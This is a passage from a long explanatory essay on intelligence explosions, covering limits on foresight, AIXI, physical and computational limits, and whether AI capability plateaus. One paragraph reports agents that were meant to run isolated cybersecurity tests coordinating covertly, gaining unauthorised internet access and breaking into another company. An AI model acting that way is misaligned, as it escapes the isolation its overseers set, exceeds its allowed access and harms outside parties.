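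Kurzweil's horizon is also only a partial limit on foresight. He said that seeing past it is difficult but not impossible, and that people can make meaningful statements about what lies beyond. In the same reply, he predicted that computers in the 2040s would be billions of times more powerful than needed to simulate a human brain. He used the event-horizon school's metaphor but kept forecasting like a member of the accelerating-change school, a combination that Yudkowsky's division rules out.

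### Inside and outside an accelerating society

Kelly also thought that people living through such a transition would not notice it, just as the first people to speak probably didn't notice that they had begun to use language. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) contains a more precise version of a similar idea. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, and compared what the programs would experience with what people outside would see.

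If the whole simulation speeds up uniformly, its inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. If they have a window onto the real world, they see it slow down. Suppose the simulation's speed follows the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), with t in years of outside time. At outside year 9 the inhabitants have lived through 23 years, and at year 9.99 through 69. One second before year 10 they have lived through about 196 years, and they will live through an endless future in that remaining second. The singularity therefore has a date only on the outside clock. Hutter points out that this is the reverse of a black hole, where a falling astronaut crosses the horizon in a finite time by their own watch while a distant observer never sees them cross.

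Outsiders can keep up for a while by recording events and replaying them slowly. But at a thousand times human speed, one day's recording takes nearly three years to watch, so they soon fall too far behind to catch up. Eventually the recording equipment is also too slow, and outsiders can measure only coarse statistics, such as heat. Hutter adds that a society with good reason to save memory would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone without the key. He doubts that outsiders would still recognise what they saw as intelligence.

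All this assumes that the amount of matter used for computing stays fixed while the hardware keeps getting more efficient. If the society instead keeps converting more matter into computers, people will certainly notice, because it will be competing with them for resources.

Hutter's contrast shows that speed and intelligence need not increase together, and that an explosion might go unobserved. It is less useful as a model of AI research, where the researcher's surroundings do not speed up too. Hutter notes that an agent running faster than its environment gets less information per thought. An AI scientist running at a thousand times human speed would wait nearly three subjective years for the result of a one-day experiment, and people could observe the experiment.

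### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The event-horizon school usually illustrates its strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move next, a person would have to play chess at its level. This is roughly true of single moves, apart from easy cases such as a king in check with only one legal escape, but a person can predict the result of a game without playing that well. A player with an 800-point lead in Elo rating is the favourite by about a hundred to one. A beginner who guessed each of that player's moves correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption, would have about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row, but could still be 99 per cent sure who would win.

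Yudkowsky himself made this argument in 2008. Someone who believes that one player is stronger expects the game to end in a position where that player has won, without knowing which position. The belief is testable, and an onlooker can act on it by betting on the stronger player or refusing to play against them.

The forecast works because the onlooker knows the player's goal and the rules. Outside chess, people may know neither. Hutter suggests a partial substitute for knowing what a superhuman society wants. If it contains many competing agents, those that seek computing resources will tend to spread at the expense of those that don't, whatever their designers' original goals. He admits that a single mind, or a tightly regulated society, could turn out very differently.

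Even when an observer knows an agent's aim, not knowing the rules it operates under can make its actions hard to predict. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recount how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. An observer who expected capable agents to pursue their assigned tests hard would have been broadly right, but would not have known that they would attack another company.

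So the limit on foresight is only partial. People can often predict that a more capable agent will achieve its goal, if they know what the goal is. They are much worse at predicting the method it will use, and the side effects depend on that method.

### A horizon that recedes and one that people cross

The growth curve partly determines whether a limit on foresight resembles a sailor's horizon or the event horizon of a black hole. A sailor's horizon moves with the ship, so the sailor never reaches it, while an event horizon stays in place and a falling astronaut passes through it.

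Suppose forecasters can see ahead only until capability doubles. The table compares an exponential that doubles every five years with the hyperbola 10/(10 − t).

| Forecast made in year | Exponential: foresight ends in year | Hyperbola: foresight ends in year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |

On the exponential curve, the horizon stays five years ahead, so every date comes into view before it arrives. On the hyperbola, no forecast reaches past year 10, so the vertical asymptote is also a limit on foresight. But if no doubling can take less than a month, forecasters can see past year 10 once they are a month away from it, though only a month ahead. In a real takeoff, forecasters would therefore probably still see each date before it arrives, but with much less notice, which would be a problem for anyone whose plans take years.

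This applies to limits that come from speed. A limit that comes from superior minds could have a fixed position, since it begins when such minds start making the important decisions. But if they gain influence gradually, the limit has no sharp boundary.

The black hole comparison can also describe a point of no return, because nothing that passes the event horizon can turn back. Hutter uses it this way when he considers whether a singularity might already be unavoidable. He compares the situation to that of a spaceship that could in principle escape a black hole but has too weak an engine. This differs from a limit on foresight, because the future can remain fairly easy to predict after a point of no return has passed.

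### The horizon in 2025 and 2026

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, opens by announcing that "we are past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. He seems to have meant the point of no return. He goes on to forecast that systems able to work out new insights will probably arrive in 2026 and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, so he can't have meant that the future had become impossible to foresee. He also writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, as Kelly had argued nearly two decades earlier. The essay's optimism relies on this claim, because if the curve is smooth, people will get used to each advance before the next one comes.

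That inference is weak because a curve can be smooth and still too steep to adapt to. Altman himself also now expects a faster takeoff than he once did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage" and tried to map its risks in advance. He too treated the period ahead as dangerous but open to forecasting.

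Researchers disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2023 survey in which 53 per cent of machine-learning researchers gave at least even odds to a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. This difference is hard to interpret, because the company researchers see unpublished systems but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. According to 董 (Dong Jing) in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrote in October 2026 that many frontier researchers had only recently come to think an explosion might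 happen soon.

Hinton co-wrote the September 2026 paper with Chan and 20 others, including Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which involves no infinity. Their main calculation assumes that AI has taken over all AI research, and uses estimates of the returns ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of the field. Software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth takes about five weeks.

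The doubling times in the same equation add up to about 19 months, so software quality becomes infinite less than two months after the paper's calculation stops. The authors reject that part of the model because some problems have to be solved in sequence, hardware has a maximum speed, and the returns ratio must eventually fall below 1. Their warning depends only on the first 17 months, so it would still hold if growth levelled off immediately afterwards.

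The 17-month figure is uncertain. Two of the three estimates of the returns ratio have ranges that extend below 1, where progress would fade. The authors say that rapid growth in computing power during the period studied may have inflated the estimates. The calculation also treats improvement as continuous, while a major training run can take three months or more. The third doubling takes less than three months, when progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as at the start, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If every doubling needed a new training run, the tenfold acceleration would take longer than calculated. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but the authors acknowledge that nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

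### What to do before the view closes

People who expect the limit on foresight to recede as we approach it tend to recommend learning as we go. Kelly expected life to keep seeming ordinary over the next hundred years while the deeper change built up. The blog post on the singularity schools argues that a slow takeoff gives safety researchers time to run experiments, make mistakes and correct them. This is reasonable if the mistakes are recoverable and come with enough warning, which a slow start alone does not guarantee.

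Vinge thought competition would make the singularity unavoidable if it was possible, and expected its immediate trigger to surprise even the researchers involved. He also thought people could influence how it began, as a small push can set off an avalanche, but admitted that the right push might be hard to identify.

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving, so that governments can detect an explosion early. They also want governments to consider limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and to write emergency plans in advance. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, and the paper ends by warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close." This warning is about the time available to respond, and it would hold even if everyone could foresee exactly what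 was coming.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* makes a similar case about a century of technological progress happening in a few years. If that century took four years, a law that needed two years to draft and pass would come into force after fifty years' worth of change. The paper argues that people cannot always leave the resulting problems to more capable AI, partly because some decisions will be hard to reverse.

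Preparing early also carries risks. Chan and colleagues warn that if a power to slow AI research is badly designed, a government could misuse it to hold back every company except one it favours. They also concede that it is hard to define exactly when an intelligence explosion has begun, which is a serious problem for any plan that waits for a signal. Forecasting records could help, because if progress is accelerating, predictions made a year ahead should get worse each year, even if forecasters are as skilful as before. Those growing errors would show that foresight was shrinking before anyone could agree on whether the singularity had started.

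## What limits machine intelligence in principle?

The equations for recursive self-improvement contain no ceiling, so anyone who adds one has to explain what causes it. The highest ceilings come from the definition of intelligence, the physics of computers, and the limits of proof and search. These ceilings are real, but most are so far above today's machines that they help little in predicting when growth will slow.

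### A score with a maximum

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale for measuring the intelligence of any agent. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

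An agent's score is the sum of its rewards over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
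- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ (upsilon) is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it plays one fairly complex game superbly and fails almost everywhere else.

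The score can't exceed 1 because V is never more than 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. Each weight, 2^(−K), is the chance that random coin flips fed to the reference computer spell out a particular program of K bits. The computer accepts no program that is the beginning of another, so the same flips can't spell out two programs, and the chances can't add up to more than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add that no agent can score exactly 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

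AIXI, an agent Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives each the weight from the formula, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. The score is this expected reward, calculated before the agent has observed anything, so AIXI gets the maximum by construction. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from AIXI's equations.

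To see what the maximum means, suppose there were only two environments, with weights 1/2 and 1/4, and each gave its entire reward for the correct first move. That move is "left" in the heavier environment and "right" in the lighter one. An agent can't tell which environment it is in before it moves, so the best it can do is go left, as AIXI does, and score 1/2. An agent that goes right scores only 1/4, although it beats AIXI in the lighter environment.

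### Why nobody can build AIXI

Calculating K requires finding the shortest program that produces a given description. Trying all the short programs in order doesn't work, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which. AIXI needs these lengths for every environment, so no computer can run it.

For some quantities that nobody can compute exactly, a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can do this for exact AIXI. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and a program can't tell from converging estimates whether they are tied. If the agent may choose any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, a program can eventually settle on its behaviour.

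Computable agents can still score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof uses an agent that copies AIXI's first moves from a stored table and then acts arbitrarily. If each reward counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, copying 90 moves brings the agent within 0.01 of the maximum score. But even if the environment can send only two signals, the table needs about 10^27 entries, and filling it in requires knowing what AIXI would do. For any machine that people could build, AIXI's score is therefore a horizontal asymptote in the strict sense.

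*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers including Legg and Hutter, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends with AIXI, also called Universal AI. On this continuum, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much further along, and would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ever more capable systems could approach AIXI from below.

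The continuum shows that human ability is not a natural maximum, but it can't be used to measure distances because nobody can compute where a person or a current AI system falls on it. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but the simplest versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for equal gains in intelligence. They also acknowledge that AIXI's theory has mostly not driven recent progress in AI.

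### What the maximum leaves out

The score depends on the choice of reference computer. Switching computers changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That is harmless for many purposes, but here the length is an exponent, so 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million. Leike and Hutter exploited this by choosing a computer that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to a single environment, in which one first move earns the full reward forever and the other earns nothing. An agent scores above 0.999 if it makes the winning move and below 0.001 if it always makes the other. With a suitable choice of winning move, the original AIXI scores near the bottom, and on another computer an agent that does nothing scores near the top.

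These computers are contrived, and a rule that allowed only "natural" ones would exclude them, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule. Until someone does, it isn't clear which agents are near the maximum, even though a maximum exists on every reference computer.

The weights are also open to question. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Skill at very complex work therefore hardly counts. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Even if they are right, the score has a maximum for any weights that add up to no more than 1.

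The more important objection for the question of a ceiling is that the score is an average over all possible worlds, and people live in only one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth can do better here than AIXI, which starts with none. For example, a passenger would be safer in a car driven by Google's software than in one driven by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. That answers the driving example, but the agent with the best average score need not get the best result in any one world, as the two-environment example showed.

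The maximum also comes partly from the cap on rewards. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 − 1/N to an agent that builds N power stations. An agent that builds a thousand gets 0.999 and one that builds a million gets 0.999999, so the reward barely rises while the number of stations grows a thousandfold. A success rate similarly levels off near 100 per cent while the time between failures keeps growing. The score also leaves out speed, because the environment doesn't change until the agent moves. An agent that thinks a million times faster but makes the same moves gets the same score. A ceiling on this score therefore does not limit how much an agent could build, or how fast.

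### How much computing physics allows

Physics limits what any computer can do with a given amount of energy, matter and space. The best-known energy limit comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

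Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, performs about 2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit arithmetic operations a second and draws about 1,000 watts, so it uses about 5 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits, a plausible round number, that is about 170,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing them. Engineers could in principle go below that minimum with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, but no practical large-scale reversible computer exists.

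The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Estimates of its computing power vary enormously, but Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match it. At that rate, the brain uses about a twenty-fifth as much energy per operation as the chip. Landauer's limit also casts doubt on the highest estimate that Kendiukhov cites, 10^25 operations a second. On 20 watts, the brain can erase fewer than 10^22 bits a second, so nearly all of those operations would have to happen without erasing any bits.

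Energy also limits computing speed. A logical operation moves a bit between two distinguishable states, and *Molecular Electronics* explains that a quantum system needs a minimum time to make such a change, which is shorter when the system has more energy. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* states that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Hans Bremermann had reached a similar limit in the 1960s, about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of matter.

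In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the rule to an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits, but it would have to use its whole mass as energy and run at about a billion degrees.

A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that gravity limits how precisely anything can measure time. On that basis, it lowers Lloyd's limit a thousandfold for a parallel computer and a billionfold for a serial one. It also considers a computer that stores its information in ordinary atomic nuclei.

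| One computer | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | about 10^15 | about 10^15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 × 10^15 | about 10^12 |
| One kilogram, information in atomic nuclei | at most 10^40 | about 10^25 |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5 × 10^50 | about 10^31 |

The figures for the brain are rough, and the one for memory assumes a few bits for each connection between neurons. The chip's speed is measured in arithmetic operations on sixteen-bit numbers, while the physical limits are measured in changes to single bits. Even if each arithmetic operation counts as a thousand bit changes, Lloyd's limit is 32 orders of magnitude above the chip's speed.

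How much performance can still improve therefore depends on which limit applies. Ordinary chips at today's power could improve by a factor of about 170,000 before reaching Landauer's minimum. If performance doubled every two years, they would get there in about 35 years, while Lloyd's limit would be about 215 years away. If performance instead followed the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), with t in years and today's performance as 1, it would pass both limits in the last 31 minutes before year 10, so the choice of limit would hardly affect the date.

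Jacob Bekenstein's limit on memory, from 1981, is that the information inside a sphere can't exceed an amount proportional to its radius times its energy. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, far more than Lloyd's laptop could store. A black hole reaches the limit exactly. If the laptop were compressed into one, it could still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, but on only about 4 × 10^16 bits.

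No signal travels faster than light, so compressing the computer would reduce communication delays. Each bit in the uncompressed laptop can flip about 10^19 times a second, which means it flips billions of times before a signal crosses the litre. Such a computer can't act as one fast sequential mind and has to do most of its work in parallel. This limit matters much less for a machine that works at human speed. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain, while light could cross a machine 450 kilometres wide in the same time.

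The speed of light also limits growth in resources. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and Ord notes that growth beyond it would be slow and cubic. A civilisation that spreads outwards at a constant speed fills a sphere, so in twice the time it reaches at most about eight times as many stars. Cubic growth has no vertical asymptote, and it has no ceiling at least until the expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

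### Questions no program can always answer

Other limits would remain even on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose some program H could. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

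This matters outside computer science because many open questions in mathematics are halting problems. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is that this program never stops.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is closely related to Turing's result on the halting problem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. If such a system could prove every true statement about whole numbers and no false ones, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it found one showing that a given program stops or one showing that it never does. Turing proved that no computer can solve the halting problem, so any formal system that proves no false statements about whole numbers must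 leave some true ones unproved. Mathematicians can add one of these as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will still leave others unproved.

Neither theorem stops a machine's abilities from growing. A more intelligent machine could settle more halting problems and prove more theorems than people can, and could keep doing so indefinitely, but it can't have one method that settles every case.

The theorems apply to people too if a computer can in principle simulate a human brain. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. Genewein and colleagues mention his proposal as a dissenting view. If he is right, Turing's proof might not apply to people. However, nobody has shown that people can reliably solve the halting problem, and engineers might be able to build the same physics into a machine.

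### Searches that are too long

A computer could solve many problems by trying every possibility, but there are too many to try. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. Since a million is roughly 2^20, a computer with a million times more power can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

The table is based on the generous assumption that each operation checks a whole combination. Its last row uses Lloyd's estimate, cited in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), that the universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations so far.

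| Computer | Combinations checked | Yes-or-no choices |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 for a year | 6 × 10^22 | 75 |
| A million B200s for a year | 6 × 10^28 | 95 |
| The ultimate laptop for a year | 2 × 10^58 | 193 |
| The universe so far | 10^120 | 398 |

If computing power doubles every year, exhaustive search can handle one more yes-or-no choice each year. Exponential growth in computing power would therefore produce only linear progress with this method. The same arithmetic applies to people, who can perform far fewer operations.

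But people and machines usually don't have to check every possible answer. In 2006 researchers proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, but their methods could rule out nearly all of the routes without checking each one. When the best answer can't be found, a nearly optimal one is often enough. Chess programs, for example, can beat every human player without solving chess.

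Intractability is a weaker limit than the halting problem. It usually describes the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well with far less computing. Intelligence can also help more than raw speed, because a better idea can remove most of the search. Some problems may have no good shortcut, but computer scientists have not proved which ones. The P versus NP question, whether a fast method exists for every problem whose answers are quick to check, is still open.

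A recent claim shows how uncertain these limits can be. The exponential time hypothesis is that any method for solving 3-SAT must take exponentially growing time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing n true-or-false settings that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three settings. The worst-case running time of the best methods known before this year grows roughly as 1.31^n, so a million times more computing power lets them handle about 50 more settings, compared with about 20 more for exhaustive search.

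On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer, but that no independent expert had yet validated it. Anthropic claimed the same result. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis.

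If the proof is correct, the time grows more slowly than any exponential. For example, if a method took 2^√n steps, which is not the rate OpenAI claims, a budget of 2^75 steps would cover 5,625 settings, and a million times more power would raise this to 9,025. The claimed method is much less useful at present, and Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes its practical effect as very limited because of the computing power it needs. The claimed result also leaves P versus NP open. No better algorithm can overturn the halting problem or incompleteness, because these are theorems, whereas the hypothesis was only a conjecture.

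### Lower ceilings

Genewein and colleagues caution that knowing the fundamental limits rarely settles whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

Growth could stop far below any of these limits. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

| Ceiling | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can lose a game that is stacked against it |
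| Intelligence per unit of resource | The best possible hardware and algorithms still have limited matter and energy |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its computing power far less well than another design could |
| Training data | The available data lacks much of what some skills require, such as knowledge that people can't put into words |
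| The starting system | The first self-improving AI may have flaws that stop its progress before any other ceiling does |

A new kind of chip or algorithm could raise some of these ceilings, and growth that had levelled off could then resume. A self-improving AI might not be able to make such an advance itself, because the flaws that stopped its progress might also stop it from finding a better design.

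Ord also points out that growth can stop because a system becomes too large or complex to improve, even if it is nowhere near perfect. Suppose capability follows the worked example's feedback rule, with the same kind of brake as an S-curve:

dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/100)

The ceiling is 100, or 1,000 if the brake is ten times weaker. Neither number has anything to do with Landauer's limit or AIXI.

He criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence and produce something all-knowing or perfectly rational. An explosion might stop at any ceiling on the list. Two explosions that began with different designs might stop at different levels, even though the same laws of physics apply to both.

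## How far above human ability could a ceiling lie?

Physics and logic allow machines far more capable than people, but AI could still level off just above the best human experts. Writers who expect such a plateau cite flattening test scores, chess programs, S-curves fitted to earlier technologies, and the limited accuracy of language models' predictions. Much of this evidence reflects the limits of the tests and tasks more than those of the machines.

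### Tests with a top mark

The neurosurgeon Jeff Arle argued in *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis* (2025) that benchmark results show AI approaching an upper limit. Scores on many benchmarks have flattened, but a score that can't exceed 100 per cent has to flatten near the top, however fast the ability it measures is growing.

Suppose an AI's ability rises by the same amount every year, and its chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-curve as its ability rises past the question's difficulty. The table shows its scores on two tests, one harder than the other.

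| Year | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 95% |

Anyone who looked only at the easier test would conclude by year 4 that progress had almost stopped.

Something similar happened in 2026 with the ARC-AGI tests. In results the ARC Prize Foundation published in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in March had been 0.5 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard setup. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context, so part of a model's apparent limit can come from the tools it runs with.

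FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when the test appeared in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected errors in the problems in between, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

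A score can also level off below 100 per cent because the test is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16 per cent of the whole test, so a flawless programmer might score only about 84 per cent.

These results undermine the claim that AI was nearing its limit in 2025, but they don't show how far above people it can go. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, so an AI could get full marks there without exceeding human ability. Problems that nobody has solved are more informative. Genewein and colleagues list several claimed solutions from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. Even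 if independent mathematicians confirm them all, the problems may have gone unsolved because they had too little attention, rather than because they were beyond people.

### What chess engines can show

In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey argues that chess computers overtook human players and then improved more slowly, approaching an asymptote at a rating somewhere over 3,500. He thinks AI in general will probably reach a limit like ours, "at some multiple beyond us".

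The figure of 3,500 has no special meaning, because engines have different ratings on different lists and only differences within one list are meaningful. Stockfish 18, one of the strongest engines, was rated 3,612 on the February list in *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) and 3,803 in a hobby test by SCCT (2026) the same month. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rated it 3,829 in one chess variant with a shuffled starting position and 4,093 in another. Pohl (2026), who fixes Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and measures other versions from there, points out that engines stronger than any human no longer have a realistic human rating.

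Stockfish's improvement has hardly slowed in its developers' own tests. They report gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19, each over the version before. Version 15 came out in April 2022, so the gains amount to a little over 40 points a year, compared with about 50 in Felten's chart of earlier decades. The developers' figures are best cases, though, and in SCCT's test version 18 was only three points ahead of version 17.

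Draws explain much of this disagreement. A draw counts as half a point, so a player who draws 90 per cent of games and wins the rest averages 0.55 points a game, which gives a lead of only 35 rating points. If the weaker player improves enough to draw 98 per cent of games, the lead shrinks to 7 points, although the stronger player still never loses. In SCCT's test, the top engines drew 73 per cent of their games. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the engines ranked fifth to tenth drew between 61 and 67 per cent.

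Organisers of engine contests therefore use unbalanced openings. According to a Lichess forum post, TCEC, a leading computer-chess championship, has each pair of engines play 50 chosen openings twice, swapping sides. The organisers look for positions that the side with the advantage should win about half the time and otherwise draw. An engine gains on its opponent by winning a position that the opponent can only draw, or by drawing one that the opponent loses.

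Another remedy is to ignore draws. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, guessed that the top engines' gains would then look bigger. The gains do look bigger, but they also seem to be shrinking. Stockfish's developers count pairs of games instead of single games. By that count, version 16 won up to 12 pairs for each one it lost to its predecessor. The ratio was up to 4.5 for version 17, 4 for version 18 and a little over 3 for version 19. Howey may therefore be right that chess engines are improving more slowly, though the developers may have changed their test conditions between releases.

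The rules of chess also set a ceiling on how well anyone can play. They allow a finite number of positions, and most experts believe, though no one has proved it, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player can win only when the opponent makes a mistake. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, because a careful child can draw every game against any opponent, however intelligent.

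Even so, the ceiling in chess is well above human ability. Howey puts the limit for human players at a rating of about 3,000. On his figures, the best human would score about 5 per cent against the best machine, or roughly one draw in nine games with no wins. Engines can also become more efficient even when their results barely improve. According to Stockfish's developers, upgrading from version 14 to version 17 lets users analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality.

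Most scientific and engineering work has no equivalent of a forced draw. Improving a battery makes it more useful, and solving one problem usually exposes harder ones. However, an engine's success in chess may not carry over to such work either. A comment in Manheim's *davidmanheim s shortform* argues that machines outplay people in endgames by memorising positions or looking further ahead, rather than by judging better. That advantage could disappear in fields with far more possible actions.

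### S-curves fitted too early

In his essay *Limits of Knowledge*, Howey says that growth in AI will follow an S-curve because matter, energy and the stock of knowable things are all finite. He suspects that people have already achieved 80 per cent of what is intellectually possible, and expects the most advanced AI to be only slightly more capable than we are. He also allows that the figure might be 20 per cent, or 1 per cent. The ceiling would then be 1.25, 5 or 100 times what people have achieved so far, and the fact that it is finite doesn't make any of these figures more likely.

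Measurements of growth also can't distinguish between possible ceilings until capability is close to the ceiling. The table shows how much different ceilings reduce the proportional growth rate under the logistic equation, dA/dt = A(1 − A/K), where A is a measure of capability with no built-in maximum and K is the ceiling.

| Capability A | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
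|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

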